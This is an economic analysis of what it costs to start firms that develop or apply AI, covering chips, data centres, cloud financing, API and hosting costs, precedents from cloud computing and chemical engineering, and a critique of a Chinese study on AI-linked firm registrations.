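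For a newcomer with money and a good design, packaging and memory were probably the binding constraints in 2025. Epoch AI expects advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck too, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process. The analyst Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, and was never the silicon itself. The success of the big cloud companies' in-house chips mostly supports that view, since those companies have the engineers to replace CUDA and the purchasing power to get supplies.

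### Data centres, power and cloud customers

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, said in August 2025 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $50–60 billion. About $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia, and the other $15–25 billion pays for everything else, including land, the building, cooling and electrical equipment. A newcomer can start with a few megawatts, but the biggest customers want whole campuses. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia secured 4.25 gigawatts at a site in Ohio for OpenAI. Data centres drawing that much power would cost $210–255 billion at Huang's prices.

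Arranging a site takes longer than raising the money. A developer needs land, permission to build and a connection to the grid, and the utility may first have to add lines or power stations. Huang has said that land, power and the building's shell are "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE. Firms can avoid part of this wait. Elon Musk's xAI had its first Memphis cluster of 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days because it took over an empty factory and brought in gas turbines. If a company buys chips before it has power for them, they lose value while they sit idle.

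Established cloud providers benefit from scale because they spread the cost of software and networks over millions of customers and can often use spare capacity at one site to meet demand at another. In the BIS figures quoted by Conversable Economist (2025), Amazon had 31% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. Synergy Research put their shares at 29%, 20% and 13% in the third quarter of 2025. AI computing is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

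That trend may have since reversed. Nvidia's data-centre sales to buyers other than the giants nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, to $47.5 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated filing summary from secwatch.observer. Sales to the giants were $60.1 billion, which implies growth of about 70%. The faster-growing category combines specialist AI clouds with industrial and other corporate buyers, so it doesn't show how much each gained.

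Switching costs also protect the big cloud providers, which charge customers "egress fees" for moving data out. Gambacorta and Shreeti write in *Big techs' AI empire* that these fees exceed both the added cost of the transfer and what smaller competitors charge. But the fees matter little for training a language model. Moving a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes, out of Amazon's cloud would cost about $5,000 at standard prices, which start at 9 cents per gigabyte, while the training run could cost tens of millions.

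To switch providers, a bank whose records and software all run on Amazon's cloud would have to rebuild systems as well as move data. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act will forbid cloud providers from charging customers for switching, but such a bank would still have to rebuild its systems. Model developers and other technology companies can move a training run more easily than a bank can move its accounts, which helps explain why new clouds have sold mainly to them.

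### How CoreWeave borrowed its way in

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, which gave it GPUs and experience in finding cheap power. Its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. It could not pay for the chips it needed out of profits, so it borrowed against contracts for computing it had yet to deliver.

A large customer agrees to rent chips, typically for two to five years, and to pay whether or not it uses them. CoreWeave puts the contract into a subsidiary, which buys the chips with a loan secured by both the contract and the chips. CoreWeave installs the chips, usually in a leased building, and the customer's payments go towards the loan. Lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone provided $2.3 billion in August 2023, with Nvidia's H100 chips as collateral, and $7.5 billion more followed in May 2024. The lenders were relying on the customer's credit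 at least as much as on CoreWeave's. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

CoreWeave still paid much more for money than Microsoft would have. The 2023 loan charged over nine percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate. If a cloud borrows *K* at an annual rate *r* and repays it in equal instalments over *n* years, each year's payment is

*K* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

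Repaying a $1 billion loan for chips over five years costs $231 million a year at 5% interest and $271 million at 11%. The higher rate adds about 17% to the annual cost, which an efficient newcomer might save elsewhere. But if the chips earn enough to repay the loan for only three years, the annual payment at 11% rises to $409 million. How long the chips stay useful matters more than the interest rate, and a long contract shifts much of the risk that they lose value early to the customer.

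Nvidia has also helped by investing in CoreWeave and agreeing in September 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, were running at CoreWeave and another specialist, Nebius, in the same quarter as at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia probably helps the specialists because they depend on it, while its largest customers are designing chips to replace its own.

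This support has become very large. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* lists $29 billion of cloud agreements. It also lists credit support for AI clouds, including up to $105 billion tied to OpenAI's Ohio campus. Nvidia has also announced financing partnerships with firms such as Apollo and BlackRock, meant to bring in more than $500 billion of outside money, though the agreements were not yet final. A new cloud can therefore enter with less capital of its own than the price of a data centre suggests. But the same company may be its supplier, its lender's guarantor and one of its customers, and a fall in demand would hit all three relationships at once.

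Power probably limits how fast the industry can add data-centre capacity. But a newcomer may find a first big customer harder to get than a site, because chips and loans are much easier to obtain with a contract from a company like Microsoft or Meta.

### Data collections and paid experts

Valuable data collections are often by-products of another business. Reddit spent almost two decades accumulating its users' conversations before Google agreed to pay it a reported $60 million a year for access. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, included newspaper archives that go back much further. Licensing such a collection costs its owner little, since the material already exists. A start-up selling something similar would have to build a popular website or newspaper first, or persuade many owners to license their work through it.

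The largest technology companies hold user data that nobody else can buy. Gambacorta and Shreeti list Gmail, Instagram and LinkedIn among the sources, and note that Google changed its terms to allow training on data from Google Docs and Maps. They describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which computing helps a company build better models, whose users then generate data for the next ones. It is uncertain how strong this loop is. In their article, they refer to increasing returns from each additional unit of data, but in their policy brief they allow that returns may diminish in some contexts. Anthropic has grown without a social network or a search engine, which suggests that user data helps a model developer but is not necessary.

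Labelling firms need far less capital because they mostly sell people's time. A model developer might want 5,000 difficult tax questions with answers and a marking scheme. The labelling firm finds accountants, tests them, pays them by the hour or task, checks their work and delivers the result. Almost all of these costs rise with sales, so the firm loses little if it fails. Surge AI reached $1 billion in revenue within about four years of its founding. Mercor, which started in 2023, was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day by October 2025. It has raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, but only a small part of that before it had substantial sales.

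As models improve, it has become harder to recruit people who can improve on their answers, and a firm also has to catch workers who paste in a chatbot's answers. The main barrier is probably access to customers, since only a handful of developers buy such work in bulk, and they can switch suppliers quickly. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known labelling company. Google, which had reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, began moving its work elsewhere because a competitor owned nearly half of its supplier, and OpenAI also wound down its use of Scale. Rivals such as Surge and Mercor could take over the work within weeks, which no new chipmaker or data-centre company could have done.

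### When the largest firms own several layers

The American giants that expanded from about two layers of the supply chain to three or four have also bought into other firms across it. Frost and colleagues find that these giants accounted for nearly 70% of recent deals involving AI model companies, 33% of those involving applications and 15% of those involving computing hardware. These figures cover only deals by AI producers and exclude other investors, so they overstate the giants' share of the industry's funding. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site from which developers download open-weight models.

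One explanation is that integration is more efficient. Suppose a chipmaker and a cloud company each have a monopoly, other costs are zero, and customers buy 100 − *P* units of computing at price *P*. A single company that owned both would charge 50 and sell 50 units. If they are separate, the chipmaker charges the cloud company 50 per unit, the cloud company adds its own margin and charges 75, and customers buy only 25 units. Economists call this double marginalisation. Integration lowers the price and raises the two firms' combined profit. Neither Nvidia nor any cloud company has a complete monopoly, but Nvidia's margin is high enough for Google to save a great deal by designing its own chips.

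The other explanation is that integration gives a company control of inputs, so it can refuse to supply its rivals or serve them last when capacity is short. Frost and colleagues say that integration could drive innovation, but that tighter control of inputs could eventually restrict entry. Even efficient integration can make entry harder, because a newcomer must either compete in several layers at once or buy from a competitor.

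In cloud computing, the evidence so far favours efficiency. Gambacorta and Shreeti reported in 2025 that Microsoft required OpenAI to use its cloud exclusively and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a similar condition. Neither arrangement stayed exclusive. OpenAI now also buys from Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, and Anthropic has very large contracts with Google and Microsoft as well as Amazon, although Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with Claude. Their willingness to supply a rival is evidence against a policy of shutting rivals out. They might be less willing in a severe shortage, though, and outsiders can't see whether the terms are as good as those the clouds give their own model teams.

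The concern is more serious in chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* says Nvidia's purchasing effectively denies rivals enough production capacity. TrendForce gives a milder account in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, saying that Nvidia saw the shortages coming and booked early, while others, including Google, were slower to secure components.

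Whether these contracts harm rivals depends on whether they take existing capacity or pay for new capacity. Some clearly pay for new capacity. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chips sit, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Kinsus might not build so much without a guaranteed buyer. But the expansion will not be complete until the third quarter of 2028, and a rival chip designer will need to find its own substrates in the meantime.

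## What does it take to start a firm that applies AI?

A firm that sells a contract-review tool can open an account with a model developer, run its first tests for a few dollars and spend more only as it gains customers. It doesn't need its own chips, factory capacity or training run.

AI lowers the cost of starting such a firm in two ways. The firm can rent the model its product uses, and its founders can use AI to write code, draft documents and answer customers, so they need fewer employees. The labour saving also helps new businesses without AI in their product, such as an accounting firm that uses a chatbot to handle its correspondence.

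### Rented models and saved labour

A firm that rents a model pays for it according to use. *Model Pricing*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes the service as pay-as-you-go with no subscription. If nobody buys a startup's contract tool, the startup loses what it spent on software and a small bill for tokens. Renting therefore mainly reduces what a founder can lose before finding out whether anyone wants the product.

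Labour is usually a much larger cost for a young firm. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) covers about 95,000 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. On average these firms employed 11 people, paid them about $1.5 million a year in total and had sales of about $700,000, so investors or founders had to cover much of the payroll.

The savings so far look modest. After ChatGPT's release, employment at start-ups whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI (meaning AI could do or assist with them) fell by about 7.5% relative to start-ups with no exposed tasks. In a typical start-up, about a third of tasks were exposed, which implies a cut of 2–3%, or roughly $40,000 a year in pay. These firms had hired people before the tools existed, and a firm that plans around AI from its first day may save more. The savings also depend on the founders' technical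 skill. Among fully exposed start-ups, those whose founders had computer science degrees cut employment by about 19%, compared with 3–5% where the founders had no technical background.

Lower labour costs help downstream firms more than upstream ones. Staff made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses in 2025, so a tool that halved its need for staff would cut its costs by 7 or 8%. The same tool would cut costs by more than a third at a software start-up that spends three quarters of its money on pay.

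### API prices in late 2026

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. OpenAI charges much less for GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists Moonshot's own prices for Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026.

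The last column of the table prices one simple job, in which the model reads a 10,000-token lease once and writes a 2,000-token report.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 16 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 16 cents |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | 6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 4 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.2 cents |

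A vendor could spend $160 to try its idea on a thousand leases with the most expensive of these models. OpenAI and Moonshot both take 40% off the price of some models if the vendor can wait a few hours for the answers.

Prices have fallen fastest for the weaker models. OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 on 30 July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. The next version of Luna costs $0.10. Prices for the best models have fallen more slowly. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI launched that model in September at $10 and $50, the same prices Anthropic was charging for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. By late November each company's newest model cost a fifth less.

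Prices followed a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 and estimated that input prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagships. The estimates are rough, since time explains less than a fifth of the variation among cheap models. Du also counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship that becomes much cheaper therefore drops out of the category, which may hide part of the decline.

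The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster. Epoch AI found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, in the three years to early 2025, though it warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Customers who need only what the best model could do two years ago therefore pay far less for it now, but a founder whose product works only with the newest model saves little.

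### Why the bill can rise while prices fall

Applications also use more tokens than they used to. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that agents, which work through a task in many steps, need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If token prices fell at the rate Du estimates for mid-priced models, it would take about three and a half years to offset a fivefold increase and about seven and a half years to offset a thirtyfold increase.

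Much of the increase comes from repetition, because an agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. The bill therefore grows with roughly the square of the session's length, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. Suppose the contract tool works through the 10,000-token lease in ten steps, and the model writes 2,000 tokens at each. The tool sends 10,000 tokens at the first step and 12,000 at the second, rising to 28,000 at the tenth, for a total of 190,000. The model writes 20,000 in all. Processing the lease on GPT-6.2 Astra now costs $2.32, about 14 times as much as before.

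Developers charge much less to reread text that the model has recently processed and kept in a cache. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store the text and $0.40 per million to reread it, a twentieth of the normal input price. With caching, the ten-step review costs $1.14. Most of that, $0.80, is for output, which the discount doesn't cover.

### When hosting beats renting

Instead of renting, a vendor can host an open-weight model on chips that it buys or leases. Let *F* be the fixed cost of doing so, *v* the added cost per million tokens and *p* the price of an API. Hosting is cheaper above

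*q* = *F* ÷ (*p* − *v*)

million tokens. To take an illustrative case, suppose hosting costs $50 million plus $1 per million tokens, and an API costs $6 per million. Hosting saves $5 on every million tokens, so it pays only above 10 million million, or 10 trillion. At that volume both options cost $60 million. The contract vendor would have to process more than 800 million leases, at one reading each, to get there.

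The threshold is much lower at current prices. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost of a suitable Nvidia chip at $2.31 an hour, so running 64 of them all year costs about $1.3 million. If the vendor also spends $1.2 million a year on engineers to run the system, its fixed cost is $2.5 million, and extra tokens cost almost nothing until the chips reach capacity. Moonshot's API charges 6 cents for a single reading of a lease and about 43 cents for the ten-step review (before any fee for caching text). Hosting the model is therefore cheaper than using the API above roughly 42 million single readings a year, or 6 million ten-step reviews.

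Few start-ups review 6 million contracts a year, and the real threshold is probably higher, because $2.31 is the cost of a chip to a giant cloud company that owns it. A start-up would pay more. If its chips cost twice as much, the threshold would rise by about half.

The chips would also stand idle most of the time. In SemiAnalysis' tests of agent work, K3 cost between 3.6 and 6.5 cents per million tokens on the same type of chip. Faster answers cost more because fewer users could share a chip. At those rates, 64 chips could process at least 20 trillion tokens a year. The vendor's 6 million ten-step reviews would need about 1.3 trillion, less than a tenth of that capacity.

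Idle chips can be expensive even in a small installation. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) considers running Kimi K2, an older model with about a trillion parameters, on 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together cost $240,000. It puts their capacity at 507 million tokens a month, or 22 eight-hour days of use. If the chips last three years, the hardware alone costs about $13 per million tokens. Running them day and night would cut that to about $3, but a firm that processes contracts for lawyers would get few requests at night.

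A company that rents the same open-weight model to thousands of customers can keep its chips much busier. The marketplace OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own input price of $3 (Willison, 2026). K3's licence may discourage them from charging less, because it requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from any business that rents out models and whose group has annual revenue above $20 million.

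For most new firms that only need a capable model, renting one is much cheaper than hosting one. But firms may also host a model for reasons other than cost. A bank, for example, may refuse to let its contracts leave its own machines. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so a vendor that wants to fine-tune has to go elsewhere, and an open-weight model is the obvious choice.

### Engineers who sold chemical plants

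Economists studied upstream suppliers that make it easier to start a business downstream long before companies sold access to language models. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. These technologies are useful in many industries, keep improving, and make innovation more worthwhile for the industries that use them.

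In a simplified version, let *z* be the quality of a foundation model and *T* the effort that a vendor puts into its application. The vendor earns *zT* and its effort costs *T*²/2. Its best choice is *T* = *z*, which leaves a profit of *z*²/2. If the model becomes twice as good, the vendor doubles its effort and its profit quadruples. If starting the firm also has a fixed cost *F*, founders enter only if *z*²/2 is greater than *F*, so a better model makes it worthwhile to start firms that would have lost money before.

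Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument, which concerns innovation more than the founding of firms, implies that a model's developer and the vendors that build applications on it each invest less than would be best for the two together. The developer can't charge for everything that its customers gain, and a vendor ignores the extra profit that a good application brings the developer. Azoulay and colleagues add that innovation downstream could suffer if a few firms control foundation models. They expect newcomers to be largely confined to applications, much as outside developers write apps for smartphones that Apple and Google control.

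The chemical industry is a closer precedent for entry. After the Second World War, specialised engineering firms such as UOP designed plants and licensed the processes used in them. Christopher Freeman found in 1968 that specialist contractors had built nearly three quarters of major new chemical plants in the early and mid-1960s. Designing a process is expensive, but a firm that has done it for clients in America and Europe can design another plant elsewhere at little extra cost.

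Ashish Arora, Andrea Fosfuri and Alfonso Gambardella compared chemical processes using data on plants in the 1980s. They found that developing countries invested more in a process if more engineering firms had already supplied it in rich countries. Newcomers in developing countries could buy the knowledge that older producers had taken decades to accumulate.

A rented model lowers the barrier further in one way, because an API customer needs neither the knowledge nor the equipment, while the buyer of a chemical plant still had to pay for the plant. But the buyer then owned the plant, and the engineering firm that supplied it seldom made chemicals itself, whereas an API customer has to keep paying a supplier that may sell a competing application. The chemical evidence therefore supports the claim that specialised suppliers help firms to enter more strongly than it supports any claim about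 how long those firms last.

### How Amazon's cloud changed start-ups

Cloud computing provides the best evidence on what happens when start-ups can suddenly rent an expensive input. Until 2006, an internet start-up had to buy servers, networking equipment and database software before it knew whether it had customers. That year, Amazon began renting out storage and computing in small amounts.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, used this as a natural experiment. Their data cover almost 9,000 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010. They compared industries where many firms worked online, such as software, retail and consumer information services, with industries that had little use for rented servers, such as drugs, medical devices and semiconductors. Their method, difference-in-differences,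 compares the change over time in one group with the change in the other, so a general boom or slump in venture capital should affect both sides.

First funding rounds in the online industries shrank by about 20% relative to those in other industries. The number of firms receiving a first round each year rose from about 375 to over 700 in the online industries, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere. The founders were slightly younger on average, and fewer had started a company before.

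Amazon's cloud let these firms postpone their large investment until they knew they had customers. It did not make them cheaper to run once they had grown. Renting costs more per unit than owning, and the gap in total funding disappeared by the third year among firms that survived that long. Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money.

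Ewens and colleagues explain the rush of new firms with a small model. An investor puts in *X* to see whether an idea works, with a probability *p* that it does. If so, the investor puts in a further *Y* for a chance *s* of a payoff *V*. The first investment is worth making only if *p* is greater than

*X* ÷ (*sV* − *Y*)

Suppose the second round costs $10 million and gives a 40% chance of $100 million. If the first test costs $4 million, it needs at least a 13.3% chance of success for investors to break even. If it costs $2 million, 6.7% is enough. Cheaper tests therefore let investors fund firms that are more likely to fail but just as valuable if they succeed.

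The start-ups' later performance largely fits this account. Among start-ups backed by established investors (those with at least three deals before 2006), the ones in the online industries became about 5 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2015, relative to those in the other industries. Across all investors, the increase was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Start-ups that raised a second round gained about 20% more in value between rounds. Companies backed by established investors were also worth more per dollar invested when they listed or were sold. Gupta and colleagues summarise the cloud's effect as weaker long-term performance, which reflects the extra failures but leaves out the larger successes.

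The study is a limited guide to AI because it covers only firms that raised venture capital, and because other things, including open-source tools, were also making software cheaper to write at the time. Ewens and colleagues argue that those tools had spread too early to explain a change in 2006.

Renting a model, like renting a server, should make the first test cheap, but not necessarily make a large firm cheap to run. AI that saves labour may also lower later costs, because a firm pays staff at every stage. Gupta and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, first funding rounds shrank by about 12% at venture capital firms that had invested in industries and states more exposed to generative AI. Unlike Ewens and colleagues, they also found that exposed start-ups raised more money afterwards, which they attribute to higher productivity.

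### What a new firm still has to find

If every vendor can rent the same model, the model can't make one vendor's product better than another's. Cen and colleagues expected that if a few firms came to dominate AI applications, it would be because of advantages that predate AI, such as industry-specific data or exclusive relationships with valuable clients.

New firms most obviously lack customers. Before a company gives its contracts to an unknown supplier, it will want to know that the supplier is secure, insured and likely to be in business next year. The company's existing software supplier has already passed those checks and can add an AI feature to a product that the company's lawyers use every day. Coding tools worsen the newcomer's disadvantage in one respect, because they also make it cheap for the existing supplier to copy a good feature.

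Industry knowledge costs far more than tokens. Suppose the contract vendor wants to test its tool on 500 leases, and a lawyer needs two hours per lease to decide the right answer. At $300 an hour, the lawyers cost $300,000, while running GPT-6.2 Astra over the same leases once costs $80. A founder who has practised property law can do some of the lawyers' work and will know which mistakes a client would find unacceptable.

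Lack of access to private data can keep a firm out altogether. The American start-up Ross Intelligence built an AI tool for legal research. After Thomson Reuters declined to license its legal database, Westlaw, Ross trained the tool on material derived from it. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and within months Ross announced that it would close because it couldn't afford the case. In February 2025 a federal court ruled that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Foundation models have since made it less necessary to train on such a database, but lawyers still want answers that link to the current law, and the best-organised collection of it is privately owned.

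Regulators control entry to some industries. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease generally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. A 2010 survey of medical device companies by Josh Makower and colleagues put the average cost of bringing a low-to-moderate-risk device to market at $31 million, including $24 million for steps linked to the regulator. The survey had a low response rate, and software should cost less than a physical device. Still, even a tenth of that sum would exceed what most founders can spend before their first sale, and cheaper tokens do not reduce this cost. A tool for company lawyers needs no such approval, which may be one reason so many start-ups sell to office workers.

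A firm that uses AI heavily has to budget for computing. A vendor that runs a million ten-step contract reviews a year on GPT-6.2 Astra pays about $1.1 million, even with caching. The start-ups that Gupta and colleagues studied had raised an average of about $3 million each since they were founded. A vendor that charges a fixed subscription loses money on the customers who use its product most. Vendors can reduce the bill by sending easy contracts to a cheaper model. If GPT-6 Luna handled nine tenths of the reviews, the bill would fall to about $130,000, but the vendor would have to know which tenth needs the better model.

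## In China, did new firms appear mainly on the adopting or the developing side?

The main Chinese study, *AI as Cofounder* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), found about four times as many extra firms in lines of business that apply AI as in those that supply it. It used 12.8 million company registrations to compare neighbourhoods that had produced AI patents with those that hadn't. After ChatGPT's release, the neighbourhoods with patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others.

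This is weaker evidence of a downstream boom than it appears. New Chinese firms lean towards applications anyway, by about 2.6 to one on the study's labels, and its upstream label covers many firms unrelated to AI development. It is also uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. China ended its zero-Covid policy within days of ChatGPT's release, and a year later it passed a law that gave founders a reason to register smaller companies.

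### Registrations, hexagons and patents

The registrations run from January 2021 to December 2024. Each record includes the company's address, a description of its business, its shareholders and executives, and its registered capital, which is the sum the shareholders promise to put in. In the study, a firm counts as small if its registered capital is below 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and large otherwise.

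The data exclude individually owned businesses, the legal form most Chinese shopkeepers and freelancers choose. China registered about 22.58 million of them in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Number of individually owned businesses in China hits 124m* (2024). A designer who goes freelance with the help of a chatbot would probably be in that group, so the study misses many of the smallest adopters.

The study also seems to miss many companies. China gained about 27,000 enterprises a day in 2023 and 24,000 a day in 2024, according to the 2024 and 2025 editions of the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. That is about 18.6 million in two years, while the study includes 6.9 million for the period after ChatGPT's release. Different definitions may explain part of the gap.

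Cai and colleagues divided China into hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres each, and at least one firm registered in 166,156 of them. They measured local AI expertise by counting the AI patents that organisations in each cell had filed between 2010 and 2019. Of those cells, 10,183 (6%) had any. Expertise could vary widely within a city. In Beijing, they counted 63,818 AI patents in Haidian, the university district, and 73 in Xicheng.

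They reasoned that people in places with AI expertise would be quicker to see what ChatGPT could do and to build a business with it. ChatGPT was never officially available in mainland China, but some people reached it through proxies, and Baidu, Alibaba and others released substitutes during 2023. The economist Yilin Yang therefore thinks any effect probably began in mid-to-late 2023 (Yang, 2026, a discussion of the paper).

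### Difference-in-differences with two neighbourhoods

Suppose one cell in a city has AI patents and gets 40 new firms a quarter before ChatGPT and 50 afterwards, while a nearby cell without AI patents goes from 10 to 15. Some of the first cell's 10 extra firms would have appeared anyway, perhaps because the city's economy was recovering. If the recovery brought both cells the same number of firms, it accounts for 5 of those 10, and AI expertise accounts for the other 5. The estimate is the difference between the two increases, (50 − 40) − (15 − 10) = 5.

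The study does this for all the cells at once with a regression:

*Y* = *β* × *Post* × *HighAI* + *μ* + *λ* + *ε*

*Y* is the number of new firms in a cell in one quarter. *Post* is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it, and *HighAI* is 1 if the cell has at least one AI patent. *μ* is each cell's usual level for that season, *λ* captures citywide changes in that quarter, and *ε* is the remaining variation. *β* is the number of extra firms, which is 5 in the example.

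Cai and colleagues estimate *β* at 5.04, with a standard error of 1.40, so chance would be very unlikely to produce it. The number of small firms rose by 7.70 per cell and quarter, and the number of large ones fell by 3.12. These changes don't add up to 5.04 because some records lack registered capital. Before ChatGPT's release, firm counts in the two kinds of cell had moved in parallel.

Multiplying 5.04 by 10,183 cells and eight quarters gives about 410,000 extra firms, or 6% of all the new firms the study counted after ChatGPT's release. This calculation assumes that none of the extra firms in the AI cells would otherwise have registered in neighbouring cells. If a founder registers in a technology park instead of the next cell, one cell gains a firm and the other loses one, so the difference between them grows by two even though the national total is unchanged.

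### Five extra firms, compared with what?

The five extra firms were an increase of about 12%, since the cells with AI patents had about 41 new firms a quarter. The study's slides instead compare the five firms with an average of 4.82 new firms per cell and quarter, which makes it look as if entry doubled, but that average includes tens of thousands of nearly empty cells.

A few extreme cells account for much of the estimate. Capping the highest 0.1% of values lowers it to 3.69 if the cap is set separately for each quarter, and to 2.52, half the original, if it is set once for the whole period. One cell recorded 9,678 new firms in a single quarter, more than 100 a day in an area of 5 square kilometres.

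Most of those firms probably did not operate there. Chinese local governments allow "cluster registration", in which hundreds of companies share one address without being present. Yang reports that an address in one of Shanghai's registration zones costs about 2,000 yuan a year. Even among publicly listed companies, about a third have headquarters away from their registered address. Some of the increase may therefore reflect where founders found it convenient or profitable to register.

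A bigger problem is that the regression measures the increase in the number of new firms, not the percentage increase. In the example, the number rose by 25% in the cell with AI patents and by 50% in the cell without them, yet the estimated effect of AI expertise is five extra firms. Cells with AI patents had far more new firms to begin with, so an equal percentage rise everywhere would also look like an effect of AI expertise.

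A uniform percentage rise in entry could produce an estimate as large as the study's even if AI expertise had made no difference. The study counted 5.95 million new firms before ChatGPT and 6.87 million after. Its quarterly averages imply that each period lasted eight quarters, so entry rose by about 15%. If entry had risen by that percentage in every cell, a typical cell with AI patents would have gained 6.0 new firms a quarter, from a starting level of about 39. A typical cell without them would have gained 0.35, from a starting level of 2.2. The estimate would then be 5.6, slightly more than the study found.

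The same calculation applies to small firms, which increased by 76% nationwide, and to large ones, which decreased by 19%. It also applies to a stricter comparison that matched each AI cell with the five nearest cells that had no AI patents. Those neighbours had about 14 new firms a quarter, many more than the average cell.

| Change in new firms per cell and quarter | Same-city estimate | If every cell had changed by the national percentage | Nearest-cells estimate | If every cell had changed by the national percentage |
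|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | +5.0 | +5.6 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Small firms | +7.7 | +9.0 | +6.6 | +6.3 |
| Large firms | −3.1 | −4.3 | −2.6 | −3.1 |

These are rough calculations from published averages, but the match is close. Generative AI may still have raised entry by a similar percentage across the country, but a comparison between cells couldn't detect that. The only evidence for it would be the national rise, which has several other possible causes. The parallel movement before ChatGPT doesn't settle the question either, because national entry was fairly steady then and equal percentage changes would have left no gap.

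The one result on the other side comes from Cai and colleagues, who say they also matched cells within each city by how many firms each had before ChatGPT, and that AI-intensive cells still saw stronger growth in small firms. This is the right kind of test, but the slides give no estimate, so it is hard to know how much of the effect remained. A regression on percentage changes would measure that directly.

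### What the placebo tests rule out

A placebo test repeats an analysis with a cause that should have no effect. The authors ran three of them.

In one, they used patents that had nothing to do with AI. Places with many AI patents usually have many others as well, so they first predicted each cell's other patents from its AI patents, and then flagged the quarter of cells that most exceeded the prediction. The flagged cells gained only 0.16 extra firms, with a standard error of 0.48. Patenting in general therefore doesn't seem to have attracted new firms. (If the flagged cells were no busier than the rest, equal percentage growth would give the same result.)

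However, the adjustment removes whatever AI patents share with other patents, including most of what makes a place a technology hub. Haidian has universities, investors and many engineers as well as AI patents. The economist Hui Chen suggests that the patents may simply mark such hubs (Chen, 2026, in *AI as “Co-founder”*). Yang proposes using earlier employment in information technology, or the density of software firms, to check whether technology districts without AI patents had the same increase.

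Another test flagged cells that had more start-ups before 2019 than their AI patents would predict. These cells gained 0.78 extra firms. Because this is far below 5.04, the paper concludes that AI expertise matters much more than general business activity. But most of the flagged cells were much less active than those behind the 5.04 figure. The 0.78 gain is 16% of the 4.8 new firms in an average cell, and it would still be 8% if every new firm in China had registered in the flagged half of the cells. In percentage terms, a history of start-ups had about as much effect as a history of AI patents.

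Finally, the authors gave the AI label to 10,183 cells at random and repeated the regression 100 times. The average estimate was 0.06, which makes a statistical fluke very unlikely. But random labels also break the link with a neighbourhood's other characteristics, so the test can't separate the effect of AI expertise from that of busy streets or technology parks.

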